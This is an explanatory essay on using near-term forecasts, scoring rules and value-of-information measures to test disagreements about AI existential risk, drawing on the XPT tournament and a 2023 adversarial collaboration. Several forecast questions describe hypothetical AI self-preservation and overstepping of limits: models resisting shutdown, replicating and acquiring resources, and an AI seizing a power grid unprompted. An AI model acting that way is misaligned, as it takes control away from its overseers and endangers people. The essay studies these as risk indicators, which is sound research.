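# Testing long-run AI risk views with near-term forecasts

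## The disagreement and the proposal to test it early

Researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who thinks the probability is effectively zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. The dispute usually concerns the years up to 2100, which is too long to wait to see who was right. Some forecasting researchers have therefore proposed an indirect test between a "concerned" side, which puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 above roughly 10%, and a "skeptical" side, which puts it below roughly 1%. Both sides forecast whether certain events will happen within a few years, and whoever sets the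 questions picks events whose outcome should favor one view over the other.

### The gap between experts and superforecasters

The fullest measurement of the disagreement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were a mix of experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers, and superforecasters, generalists who had made accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that persuaded others. They could not pay for accuracy within a reasonable time on forecasts for dates after 2030, so for those they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted the others' forecasts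 and earned more the closer the prediction came.

The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar and the institute published the median probabilities that 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts gave to AI causing each outcome.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
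|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was between five and six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction about eight times as likely. Their views on nuclear war were much closer. The two groups don't divide neatly into concerned and skeptical, since some superforecasters are quite worried about AI and many AI experts are not.

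The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited figures from the full report showing that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% against 19%. Estimates of very small risks are uncertain too. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, concedes in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody yet knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. This is a reason to treat the 3% and 0.38% estimates as rough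 indications of two attitudes.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, even though good arguments could earn money. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when an embarrassing score is a distant prospect. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. That pattern would also appear if those people expected the danger to come late.

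The tournament's format may have played a part. Peter McCluskey, one of the more concerned superforecasters, complained that it spread participants' efforts to persuade each other across 59 questions. He would rather have argued about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes his account. It also reports that the institute followed up with a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that most of them did not change their forecasts.

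### Why waiting will not settle it

If AI has not driven humanity to extinction by 2100, that outcome will barely help us choose between a forecaster who put the risk at 0.38% and one who put it at 3%. The first gave that outcome a probability of 99.62%, and the second gave it 97%. Someone who had trusted the two equally should then put 50.7% of their trust in the lower forecast (0.9962 divided by the sum of 0.9962 and 0.97), a shift of less than one percentage point after eight decades. Extinction would favor the higher forecast by about eight to one, but fewer than 5,000 people would be left to learn from it.

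The proposal starts from a guess that concerned and skeptical forecasters give different risk estimates because they hold different models of how AI works and how societies respond to it. If so, they should also disagree about other things, some of which should be observable within years.

Field's survey of 111 AI researchers and engineers gives the guess some support. He found two clusters of belief. People in one see AI as a controllable tool. They expect that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can turn them off if they misbehave. People in the other see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect drives toward self-preservation to emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. These claims are about machines, which people can examine. However, only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and the attitudes he found are still some way from dated predictions.

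Two different models can also make the same predictions for years before they diverge. In the XPT, the groups' forecasts differed little or not at all on three questions about how AI systems would score on standard benchmarks in 2030. The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* likewise reports much more agreement on nearer-term AI outcomes than on AI risk. A near-term question picked at random will therefore probably not separate the groups, so the proposal depends on finding questions that do.

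### The 2022 plan

A few months before the XPT, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, set out how such questions might be found and used. Philip Tetlock is the psychologist whose earlier tournaments identified the superforecasters. The three describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions that resolve quickly and cleanly often have doubtful relevance to humanity's fate, while those that are plainly relevant resolve too late to guide policy. They proposed to address both problems.

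To keep the questions relevant to long-run risk, they proposed reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' forecasts and so gives feedback in days, even on a forecast for 2100. The XPT results show its limits as a way of deciding who is right. Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risk estimates, and the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100. But Hadshar and the institute note that the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members talk to one another a lot. People can be skilled at predicting their colleagues' forecasts even when those forecasts are all wrong.

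For rigor, they proposed short-run indicators, arranged in what they call conditional trees. These trees use conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. A conditional forecast is written P(U|C), where U is the ultimate question (here, whether AI causes the catastrophe) and C is some nearer event. For example, superforecasters who answered a survey after the XPT had given a median probability of 0.225% to AI-caused extinction by 2100 in the tournament. In the survey, their median was 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do every kind of human work, arrives by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is loose because the survey and the tournament defined extinction differently.

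A conditional tree links such forecasts. In the plan's illustration, the first branch depends on whether AI systems score above 70% on APPS, a collection of programming problems, by 2030. If they do, the forecast probability of annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045 is 45%; if they do not, it is 10%. Later branches lead to different probabilities of catastrophe. A second, deliberately bad tree starts with whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series. Forecasts of the baseball result can be scored, but the result does not change any later forecast, so the probability of such growth is 15% on both branches.

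A useful event must also have a real chance of happening. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly change anyone's estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction, but the plan's figure for its probability is below one in 100,000. Small naval clashes in the South China Sea are much more likely but barely informative. The questions worth asking are about events between these extremes.

Karger and his co-authors did not claim to know that this would work. They had no objective way to check whether people had chosen good early indicators, and they wrote that no one yet knew how fast the links between short-run and long-run events would fade. They took some encouragement from economics, where researchers have estimated how childhood programs affect adult life by using early measures that correlate with adult outcomes. Economists can find those correlations in data on many adults, but there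 is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which early signs preceded them, so forecasters have to rely on argument to link early signs to outcomes.

The plan also recommended adversarial collaboration, a practice associated with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes it as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Most importantly, the parties agree on what evidence would change their minds before anyone has seen it, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. A collaboration can fail early, and people who will not state probabilities cannot take part in this kind of test. In 2013 Tetlock attempted a collaboration with the writer Nassim Taleb on extreme risks, but they never finished the paper, partly because Tetlock did not accept that making institutions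 robust to shocks could replace estimating the probability of those shocks.

In 2023 the institute brought concerned and skeptical forecasters together for a collaboration of this sort on AI, and asked them to look for cruxes. A crux is a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's probability for the ultimate question. For a person in Field's "tool" cluster, one might be whether AI systems start to resist being switched off without being told to. The same question might not be a crux for another skeptic, whose doubts concern the practical difficulty of killing everyone.

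### How a forecast earns a score

A probability forecast attaches a number to a stated event, such as a 30% chance that it rains in Chicago tomorrow. A single forecast can hardly be judged right or wrong. A forecaster is well calibrated if, over many forecasts, events happen as often as the numbers imply, so that about thirty of a hundred events given 30% occur. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Someone who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated, but their forecasts won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

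Scoring rules reward forecasters for being informative as well. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln(*f*)

The best possible log score is 0, which a forecaster gets by being certain of the right answer. If it rains, a forecast of 30% scores −1.20 and a forecast of 60% scores −0.51. The older Brier score, 2(1 − *f*)², runs from 0 at best to 2 at worst. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock preferred the log score for existential risk because it distinguishes among small probabilities. If two forecasters give an event 1% and 0.1% and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 1.96 and 2.00, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who gave it zero scores minus infinity, which no later scores can offset.

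Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding what happened. The XPT's question on the arrival of AGI depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirmed that it had arrived. The wording of such criteria can change a forecast a lot, so two people who seem to disagree about the future may only have pictured different events. The superforecasters gave even odds that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060, but they put only 13% on AGI by 2070 in the later survey, where the definition required cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation.

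### Scoring the forecasters and updating on the event

A near-term question can bear on the long-run dispute in two ways. Its outcome can show which side forecasts better, and so whose judgment deserves more trust. Or the event itself can be evidence about the risk of catastrophe, regardless of who predicted it. These can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows.

Anna is concerned and gives the ultimate question, U, a probability of 20%. Bert is skeptical and gives it 0.5%. Someone asks them whether a certain chipmaker will double its revenue by the end of 2028. Anna says 80%, Bert says 40%, and both say the answer would not change their view of U. The revenue doubles, giving Anna a log score of −0.22 and Bert −0.92. The question has worked as a test of the forecasters, favoring Anna by two to one, but by their own account the result is no evidence about catastrophe.

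An onlooker who had trusted them equally would have given U the average of their probabilities, 10.25%. The onlooker might now give Anna two thirds of the weight, which would raise the figure to 13.5%. That entire increase depends on the assumption that skill at predicting chip sales carries over to predicting the end of humanity.

Next they consider whether, before 2030, an AI system will seize control of a national power grid for a day without any person having instructed it to. Both say 5%. Whatever happens, they will receive identical scores, and nobody will learn which of them forecasts better. Yet both would change their minds. Anna would go to 58% if it happened and drop to 18% if it did not; Bert would go to 6.2% or drop to 0.2%. (In each case the two possible later values, weighted by 5% and 95%, average out to today's figure, as they must if the forecaster is consistent.)

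A single question can serve both purposes if the two give it different probabilities and would each revise their view of U based on the answer. But serving one purpose is no evidence that a question serves the other, so real results are easy to misread. *The Extinction Tournament* mentions a leaked figure of $63 million for the cost of training GPT-4, while the superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 had been $35 million. That counts against them as forecasters of AI spending. According to the essay, though, their risk estimates would probably change little, since most participants already thought AGI likely by 2100 and disagreed mainly about its effects.

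The XPT's near-term questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025, serve mostly to score the forecasters, while the 2023 collaboration looked for events that would change minds. Its organizers left open how much being right about 2030 should increase trust in a camp's forecast for 2100. Updating on an event avoids that problem, but two sides can accept the same event as evidence and still not move closer together. In the hypothetical case, if the power grid fails, Anna and Bert both become more worried, and the gap between them grows from 19.5 percentage points to almost 52.

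## How a question's power to separate two forecasters is measured

The chipmaker's revenue favored Anna over Bert by two to one, but whoever chose that question could not have known that it would. To choose questions well, researchers need to estimate how useful a question will be before its answer arrives. If they want to score the forecasters, they estimate the expected difference between two people's scores. If they want to update on the event, they estimate the expected change in one person's view of U, or in the disagreement between two people about U. All three estimates are based on one formula, the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

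### The expected gap in scores

Suppose Anna gives an event C the probability *p* and Bert gives it *q*. If C happens, Anna's log score beats Bert's by ln(*p*/*q*). If it does not, the difference is ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)), which is negative when Anna gave C the higher probability. Assume that Anna's probability is the correct one. Her average lead is then

KL(*p*‖*q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

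This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two forecasts. It is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A lead of one nat multiplies the odds an onlooker should give Anna by about 2.7, and a lead of three nats multiplies them by about 20.

If Anna gives an event an 80% chance and Bert gives it 10%, Anna gains 2.08 nats on Bert when it happens and loses 1.50 when it doesn't. If 80% is correct, her average lead is 1.36 nats per question. An onlooker who initially trusts both equally needs a lead of 3.00 nats (the natural logarithm of 20) to favor Anna by 20 to 1, so two or three independent questions like this are enough on average. If Bert's 10% is correct instead, his average lead is 1.15 nats.

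On the chipmaker question, with forecasts of 80% and 40%, the figure is 0.33 nats, and reaching the same odds would take about nine such questions. With forecasts of 65% and 70%, the figure is only 0.006 nats, and reaching those odds would take about 500 questions. This is why the benchmark questions on which the XPT's experts and superforecasters nearly agreed could not separate the two groups.

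These are averages, and luck matters a lot when there are few questions. If Anna gives each of three independent events an 80% chance, Bert gives each 10%, and Anna is right about the probabilities, all three events will happen 51% of the time, and the odds in her favor will reach 512 to 1. Two will happen 38% of the time, leaving her at 14 to 1. The other 10% of the time, Bert will come out ahead even though his forecasts were much worse. With five such questions, Anna would have a 94% chance of passing 20 to 1. With 500 questions on which the forecasts are 65% and 70%, the worse forecaster would still be ahead about 12% of the time.

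The calculation also assumes that one of the two forecasters is right. If events that Anna puts at 80% and Bert at 10% happen 42% of the time, neither will outscore the other in the long run. A large KL divergence therefore implies a clear winner only if one of the forecasts is close to the truth.

### Why correlated questions count for less

Nats from different questions can be added together only if the questions are independent. Suppose Anna and Bert forecast whether each of two rival chipmakers will double its revenue. For each company, Anna says 80% and Bert says 10%. Treated as independent, the two questions are worth a total of 2.73 nats if Anna is right. But the companies sell to the same customers, so the first result would affect both forecasts for the second. If the first company doubles its revenue, Anna would raise her forecast for the second to 95%, and Bert would raise his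 to 70%. If it doesn't, Anna would lower hers to 20%, and Bert would lower his to about 3%.

Either way, they would disagree much less about the second company once they knew the first company's result. The second question therefore adds only about 0.20 nats, bringing the total for the pair to 1.56. If both companies succeed, adding up the log scores would favor Anna by 64 to 1. The correct figure is about 11 to 1, because Anna gave a double success a probability of 76% and Bert gave it 7%.

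The remedy is to ask for forecasts of combinations of answers. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) did this with sets of four questions. Superforecasters estimated, for example, how likely it was that the first two events would happen and the other two would not, and how likely AI-caused extinction would then be. From these forecasts, the researchers could check whether the answers were correlated and how much independent information each question provided. The method soon becomes impractical as questions are added, because four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers and ten have 1,024.

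Two people can also disagree about which questions overlap. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two hypothetical people, Arjun and Bernice. Arjun thinks in terms of "institutional competence" and expects a government to handle two crises equally well or badly, so for him a question about the second crisis adds little to one about the first. Bernice thinks about each crisis separately, so both questions matter to her. Many near-term questions about AI depend on how fast the systems improve, so a dozen of them may be only as informative as a few independent questions.

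### How much an answer would change one person's mind

For updating on the event, the KL divergence compares one person's view of U before and after learning whether C happened. The result is the value of information (VOI):

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

Each KL term is how much the forecaster would expect their log score on U to improve by using the revised probability instead of the old one. The formula weights each term by the probability the forecaster gives to the corresponding answer.

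Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the report on the 2023 collaboration, illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster called Alice. She gives U a probability of 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show behavior aimed at copying itself and avoiding shutdown, in which case she would raise her probability for U to 28%. Her probability if this does not happen follows from the other numbers:

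P(U|not C) = (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7%

The report uses base-10 logarithms, which give a KL divergence of 0.0080 if the behavior appears and 0.0027 if it does not. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a VOI of 0.0045.

That number means little by itself, so the researchers compare it with the most that any question could achieve. The best possible question would reveal U itself. Its VOI is the entropy of P(U), a standard measure of uncertainty:

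maximum VOI = −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U))

The maximum for Alice is 0.217, and her question's VOI is 2.08% of that. Unlike the raw VOI, this percent of maximum (POM) doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm. The code printed in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* labels its output as bits but uses base-10 logarithms. In bits, Alice's VOI would be 0.015.

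A forecaster can change their mind considerably over a question with a POM of only a few percent. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a person at 25% who gives an event a 20% chance and would drop to 6.2% if it happened or rise to 29.7% if it did not. That question scores only about 5%. For a person at 1%, a question with the same 20% chance scores between 9% and 10% if they would rise to 3.37% when the event happened and drop to 0.41% when it did not.

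Many participants were revising very small probabilities, and the researchers thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%, so they chose a logarithmic measure. But raw KL divergence is smaller for the first change (0.00017 in base-10 logarithms) than for the second (0.0015). Dividing by each person's maximum, which gives POM, reverses the order, with 4.9% for the first and 0.8% for the second. Comparisons between skeptical and concerned forecasters should therefore rely on POM.

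The inputs can also be inconsistent. For example, someone might give U a probability of 1%, C a probability of 10%, and U a probability of 50% if C happens. The last two numbers imply a probability of at least 5% for U. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to fix such contradictions and discarded answers that remained inconsistent. They also discarded answers that implied U was impossible or certain if C did not happen. In all, they dropped 13 of 647 sets of forecasts.

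*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* instead treats inconsistency as information. In its example, someone starts with 10% for U, thinks through a related event, and finds that the new numbers imply 13%. This is a sensible way to help people work out what they believe, but a VOI calculated from inconsistent numbers partly reflects revisions to the person's estimate of U that they could have made without learning anything about C.

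VOI does not show whether an event would itself raise or lower the risk. A forecaster might become more worried if the United States passed strict AI laws, even while believing the laws would reduce the danger, because their passage could be a sign that something alarming had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded from participants' explanations that most were answering this way, by considering everything they could infer about the world from the event.

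### Why a skeptic's expected update must be small

A consistent forecaster's possible later probabilities average out to their present one, so someone who gives U a very low probability cannot expect to become much more worried. If a skeptic is at 0.1% now and *x* is the chance that they will be at 1% or more by 2030, those cases alone contribute at least *x* × 1% to the average, so *x* cannot exceed 10%. By the same reasoning, the chance of a hundredfold rise, to 10% or more, cannot exceed 1%.

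Even the 10% is hard to reach, because the skeptic's estimate must drop to exactly zero in every other case. If it would drop only to 0.09%, the chance of it rising to 1% is at most about 1.1%. McCaslin and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a man who puts U at one in a million can assign at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to ever learning something that raises his estimate to 0.1%.

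One skeptic in the 2023 collaboration noticed this problem in their own forecast of about one in 100 million. On a call, the skeptic had guessed that events in the next seven years had perhaps a 50% chance of changing the forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. The skeptic then thought that the forecast might already be too low, and that multiplying it by ten might be right.

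A concerned forecaster can consistently expect a much larger change. Someone at 25% can give a probability of up to 77% to later falling to 2.5%. The maximum VOI is about 70 times higher for a person at 25% (0.24) than for a person at 0.1% (0.0034). A skeptic who expects to change little is therefore not necessarily being stubborn, though the arithmetic doesn't show that 0.1% was a reasonable starting forecast. To find out whether evidence could change the skeptic's mind, we have to ask what they would think if a particular event happened.

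### Red flags and green flags

Some events are unlikely but would greatly change a forecaster's mind if they happened. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a red flag if it would make the forecaster much more worried and a green flag if it would make the forecaster much less worried. They note that people who discuss AI risk often use "crux" to mean a red flag, which makes it easy to confuse the size of the update if the event happens with the expected update.

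One red flag for the skeptics was that AI would cause a large disaster by 2030, followed within three years by a much larger one. The median skeptic gave this a probability of 0.25% and would have gone from 0.1% to 1.3% if it happened. A person with exactly those numbers would get a POM of about 0.7%. Alice's question scores three times as high, although the event would raise her probability by less than half and the skeptic's by a factor of 13. (The study's group results can differ from this kind of illustration, because the researchers calculated the measure for each person before taking the median.)

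One green flag for the concerned participants was a theoretical solution to the alignment problem (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. In the group's median forecasts, such a solution had a 5% chance of appearing by 2030 and would lower the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 2%. Those figures give a POM of 1.9%.

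A question can have a low VOI even when one of its answers would be an important warning sign, because VOI weights each answer by the forecaster's own estimate of its probability, and the other side disputes that forecaster's judgment about AI. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 0.1% and would raise it to 1% if some dangerous ability appeared, but sees only a 1% chance of that happening. If a concerned colleague sees a 25% chance, using the colleague's figure in place of the skeptic's makes the VOI about 24 times as large. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated an alternative VOI of this kind, which measures how much one camp expects the other to learn. Where it differs greatly from the ordinary VOI, they see an opportunity for one camp to bet that the other will be more surprised than it expects.

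VOI also leaves out the harm that could come from missing the event. A government might want someone to watch for a disaster with a one-in-400 chance, even though the most likely result is years of reports that nothing happened. But ranking events only by how much they would change people's minds has the opposite flaw, because it favors dramatic possibilities such as the nuclear attack on Tokyo in the 2022 plan. VOI is better for choosing questions that are likely to teach us something by a certain date, while a list of red flags is more useful for deciding what to monitor and also records what a skeptic would accept as a reason for alarm.

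### Whether an answer would bring two people closer together

VOI concerns one forecaster at a time. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures the expected change in the disagreement between two. For this purpose, the disagreement between two people who give U the probabilities *a* and *b* is

D = KL(*a*‖*b*) + KL(*b*‖*a*)

The formula adds what each forecaster would gain in expected log score by adopting the other's view if the other were right. It counts both forecasters' gains because nobody knows who is right. VOD is today's D minus the D expected after C is settled. VOD is positive for a convergent crux and negative for a divergent one. Dividing VOD by today's D gives the POM, which reaches 100% if the forecasters would agree completely whatever the answer to C.

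Rosenberg and colleagues give a worked example using two real participants, a skeptic they call Blake and a participant concerned about AI risk they call Yael. The question was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Blake gave this a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%.

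To calculate an expected D, the researchers need a single probability for C. They convert both forecasts to odds, 0.176 to 1 for Blake and 0.460 to 1 for Yael, and take the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The result, 0.285 to 1, corresponds to a probability of 22.17%. An advantage of this method is that pooling their probabilities that C will not happen gives 77.83%, so the two pooled probabilities add up to 100%.

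| | Blake's P(U) | Yael's P(U) | Gap in percentage points | D in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.13 |
| If C happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.60 |
| If C does not happen | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.92 |
| Expected, with C at 22.17% | | | 21.7 | 1.07 |

The expected disagreement is 5.35% lower than today's. Blake's view barely changes whether or not the dangerous abilities appear. If they do appear, Yael becomes more worried and the gap between the two widens. If they don't, which is more likely according to the pooled forecast, Yael becomes less worried and the gap narrows.

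The report describes the change as a narrowing from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. The 21.48 comes from reducing the original gap by 5.35%, but that percentage refers to D. Averaging the two later gaps with the same weights gives 21.7 points, so the expected narrowing is about 1.0 point, not 1.2.

The scale of VOD depends on the logarithm base and on whether the two KL terms are added or averaged. In an artificial example in the report's appendix, one person is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts the probability of AI doom at 60% whether it does or not. The other gives AGI a 1% chance and doom a 1% chance, but would move the doom estimate to 60% if AGI arrived and to 0.4% if it did not. The report gives their disagreement as about 1.28 today, zero if AGI arrives and about 1.5 if it does not. At a pooled probability of 50% for AGI, VOD is about 0.52. These values match the sum of the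 two KL terms in base-10 logarithms. Using nats or averaging the terms would change VOD, but POM would still be about 40%.

The pooled probability is a compromise that neither person holds, and in Blake and Yael's case the choice of probability changes the result a lot. With Blake's own 15% for C, the expected disagreement falls by 9.6%. With Yael's 31.5%, it rises very slightly. So Blake should expect the question to bring them closer together, and Yael should not.

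This is an instance of a general rule. Suppose two people give C the same probability. Each person's later forecasts must average out to today's, so the expected gap between them in percentage points stays the same, or grows if the answer could reverse which of them has the higher forecast. Expected D cannot fall either, because KL divergence is jointly convex. When Anna and Bert both give the seizure of a power grid a 5% chance, their expected gap stays at 19.5 percentage points, but their expected D rises by about 15%.

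A convergent crux therefore has to be an event to which the two people assign different probabilities, so its result also gives evidence, though possibly weak, about which of them forecasts better. If Yael's 31.5% is correct, the METR question gives her an expected lead of only 0.09 nats over Blake, and it would take about 35 independent questions like it to reach odds of 20 to 1.

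## What the two camps chose when asked for decisive questions

Researchers wrote the questions for the XPT, but in the follow-up study, which ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants to propose their own. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts of existential catastrophe as much as possible. One of the best questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

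### Eight weeks of argument

The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, came from the XPT. All had put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed the organizers or other participants with their explanations and willingness to collaborate. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved many of them. The organizers recruited people for their disagreement, so we can't infer from the size of the gap how common either view is. They did not look for people between 1% and 10%, although a few participants turned out to be in that range.

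The ultimate question covered both extinction and a collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The camps also disagreed about less extreme disasters. When the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned camp's median was 32% and the skeptics' median was 1%.

The skeptics began by reading the case for AI risk, and most attended question sessions with outside experts, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other camp. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

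Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for forecasting questions. Every two weeks the organizers turned about 11 of them into questions, and participants spent up to ten minutes on each. After 33 of these short forecasts, they spent about an hour on each of four questions written with more care, some of which refined earlier ones. For each question they gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if it did not happen, using the same averaging rule as in Alice's example.

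### Why the forecasts moved

The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about five percentage points, and the skeptics accounted for only 0.02 of that. Their mean forecast fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%, even though their median rose. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

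Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about the danger. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. A fourth participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and a fifth had come to think that AI might take control without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it. The sixth gave no reason.

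So the news may have changed the concerned camp's views more than the skeptics did. This also casts doubt on the conditional forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues note that concerned participants often expected new AI policies to change their minds very little, yet a few changed their minds substantially when policymakers merely began paying attention. People may underestimate how much an event will change their views before it happens. If so, the study's estimates of how much each question would teach people are too low.

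### Questions that separate the camps and questions that move them

A question can be useful for scoring forecasters, for updating on the event, for both or for neither. The table shows 11 of the 37 questions. The VOI and VOD columns are percentages of the maximum, and a positive VOD means a skeptic and a concerned participant should expect their views to move closer together.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned forecast | Skeptical forecast | VOI, concerned | VOI, skeptical | VOD |
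|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% | −0.03% |
| Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence | 65% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Luke Muehlhauser's proposed AI policies adopted | 65% | 15% | 0.40% | 0.01% | −7.10% |
| AI reaches a set level of coding ability | 65% | 70% | 0.48% | 0% | −1.01% |
| US growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |
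| Widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
| Evaluators find AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% | −10.33% |
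| Declared war between major powers lasting a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% | 2.11% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% | 0% |

Every figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person.

The question about required testing separated the camps more than any other. The concerned median was 80% and the skeptical median was 10%, the same pair of forecasts that gave Anna an expected lead of 1.36 nats in the previous section. If the United States requires such testing by 2030, the result will favor the concerned median by 8 to 1, and if it does not, the result will favor the skeptical median by 4.5 to 1. But in either case, the median estimates of catastrophe would stay the same, at 21% for the concerned camp and 0.10% for the skeptical camp.

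On the AI coding question, by contrast, the camps' forecasts of 65% and 70% were so close that the answer will barely favor either one. The answer would still matter to the concerned camp, whose median risk forecast would be 25% if AI reached the required level and 16% if it did not. The skeptics' median would stay at 0.12% either way. The skeptics were not generally more doubtful about AI's capabilities, and they gave it a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems, compared with 10% from the concerned camp.

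Economic growth comes up often in debates about AI, but more than half the participants in each camp did not consider 4% US growth relevant to the risk. Some saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe. Others noted that the US had grown at that rate in the late 1990s, so they would learn little about AI from a repeat.

The question about instrumental convergence probably failed because of how the organizers worded it. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Both camps considered it important to the risk, but the question was only whether there would be four peer-reviewed examples. One concerned participant, Ume (all names are aliases), thought such examples would be easy to produce. A skeptic, Gus, had already reviewed a paper that claimed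 to have one.

The questions on testing, instrumental convergence and Muehlhauser's policies had the three widest gaps between the camps' forecasts. Two of them would not change either camp's median, and the third would be expected to push a typical pair of forecasters further apart. A researcher would rank all three near the top for scoring the forecasters, but would drop at least two if the goal were to update on the events.

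### The best question for bringing the camps together

Only four of the 37 questions had a VOI above 0.1% of the maximum for the median skeptic. One of them also did well with the concerned camp and separated the two sides' forecasts. That question, the one in Blake and Yael's example, was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

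The organizers asked this question twice, with slightly different wording. Of the 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, 49 had one of the two versions as their most convergent crux. No other question was the most convergent for more than seven pairs. Blake and Yael were the median pair, with a 5.35% reduction in disagreement.

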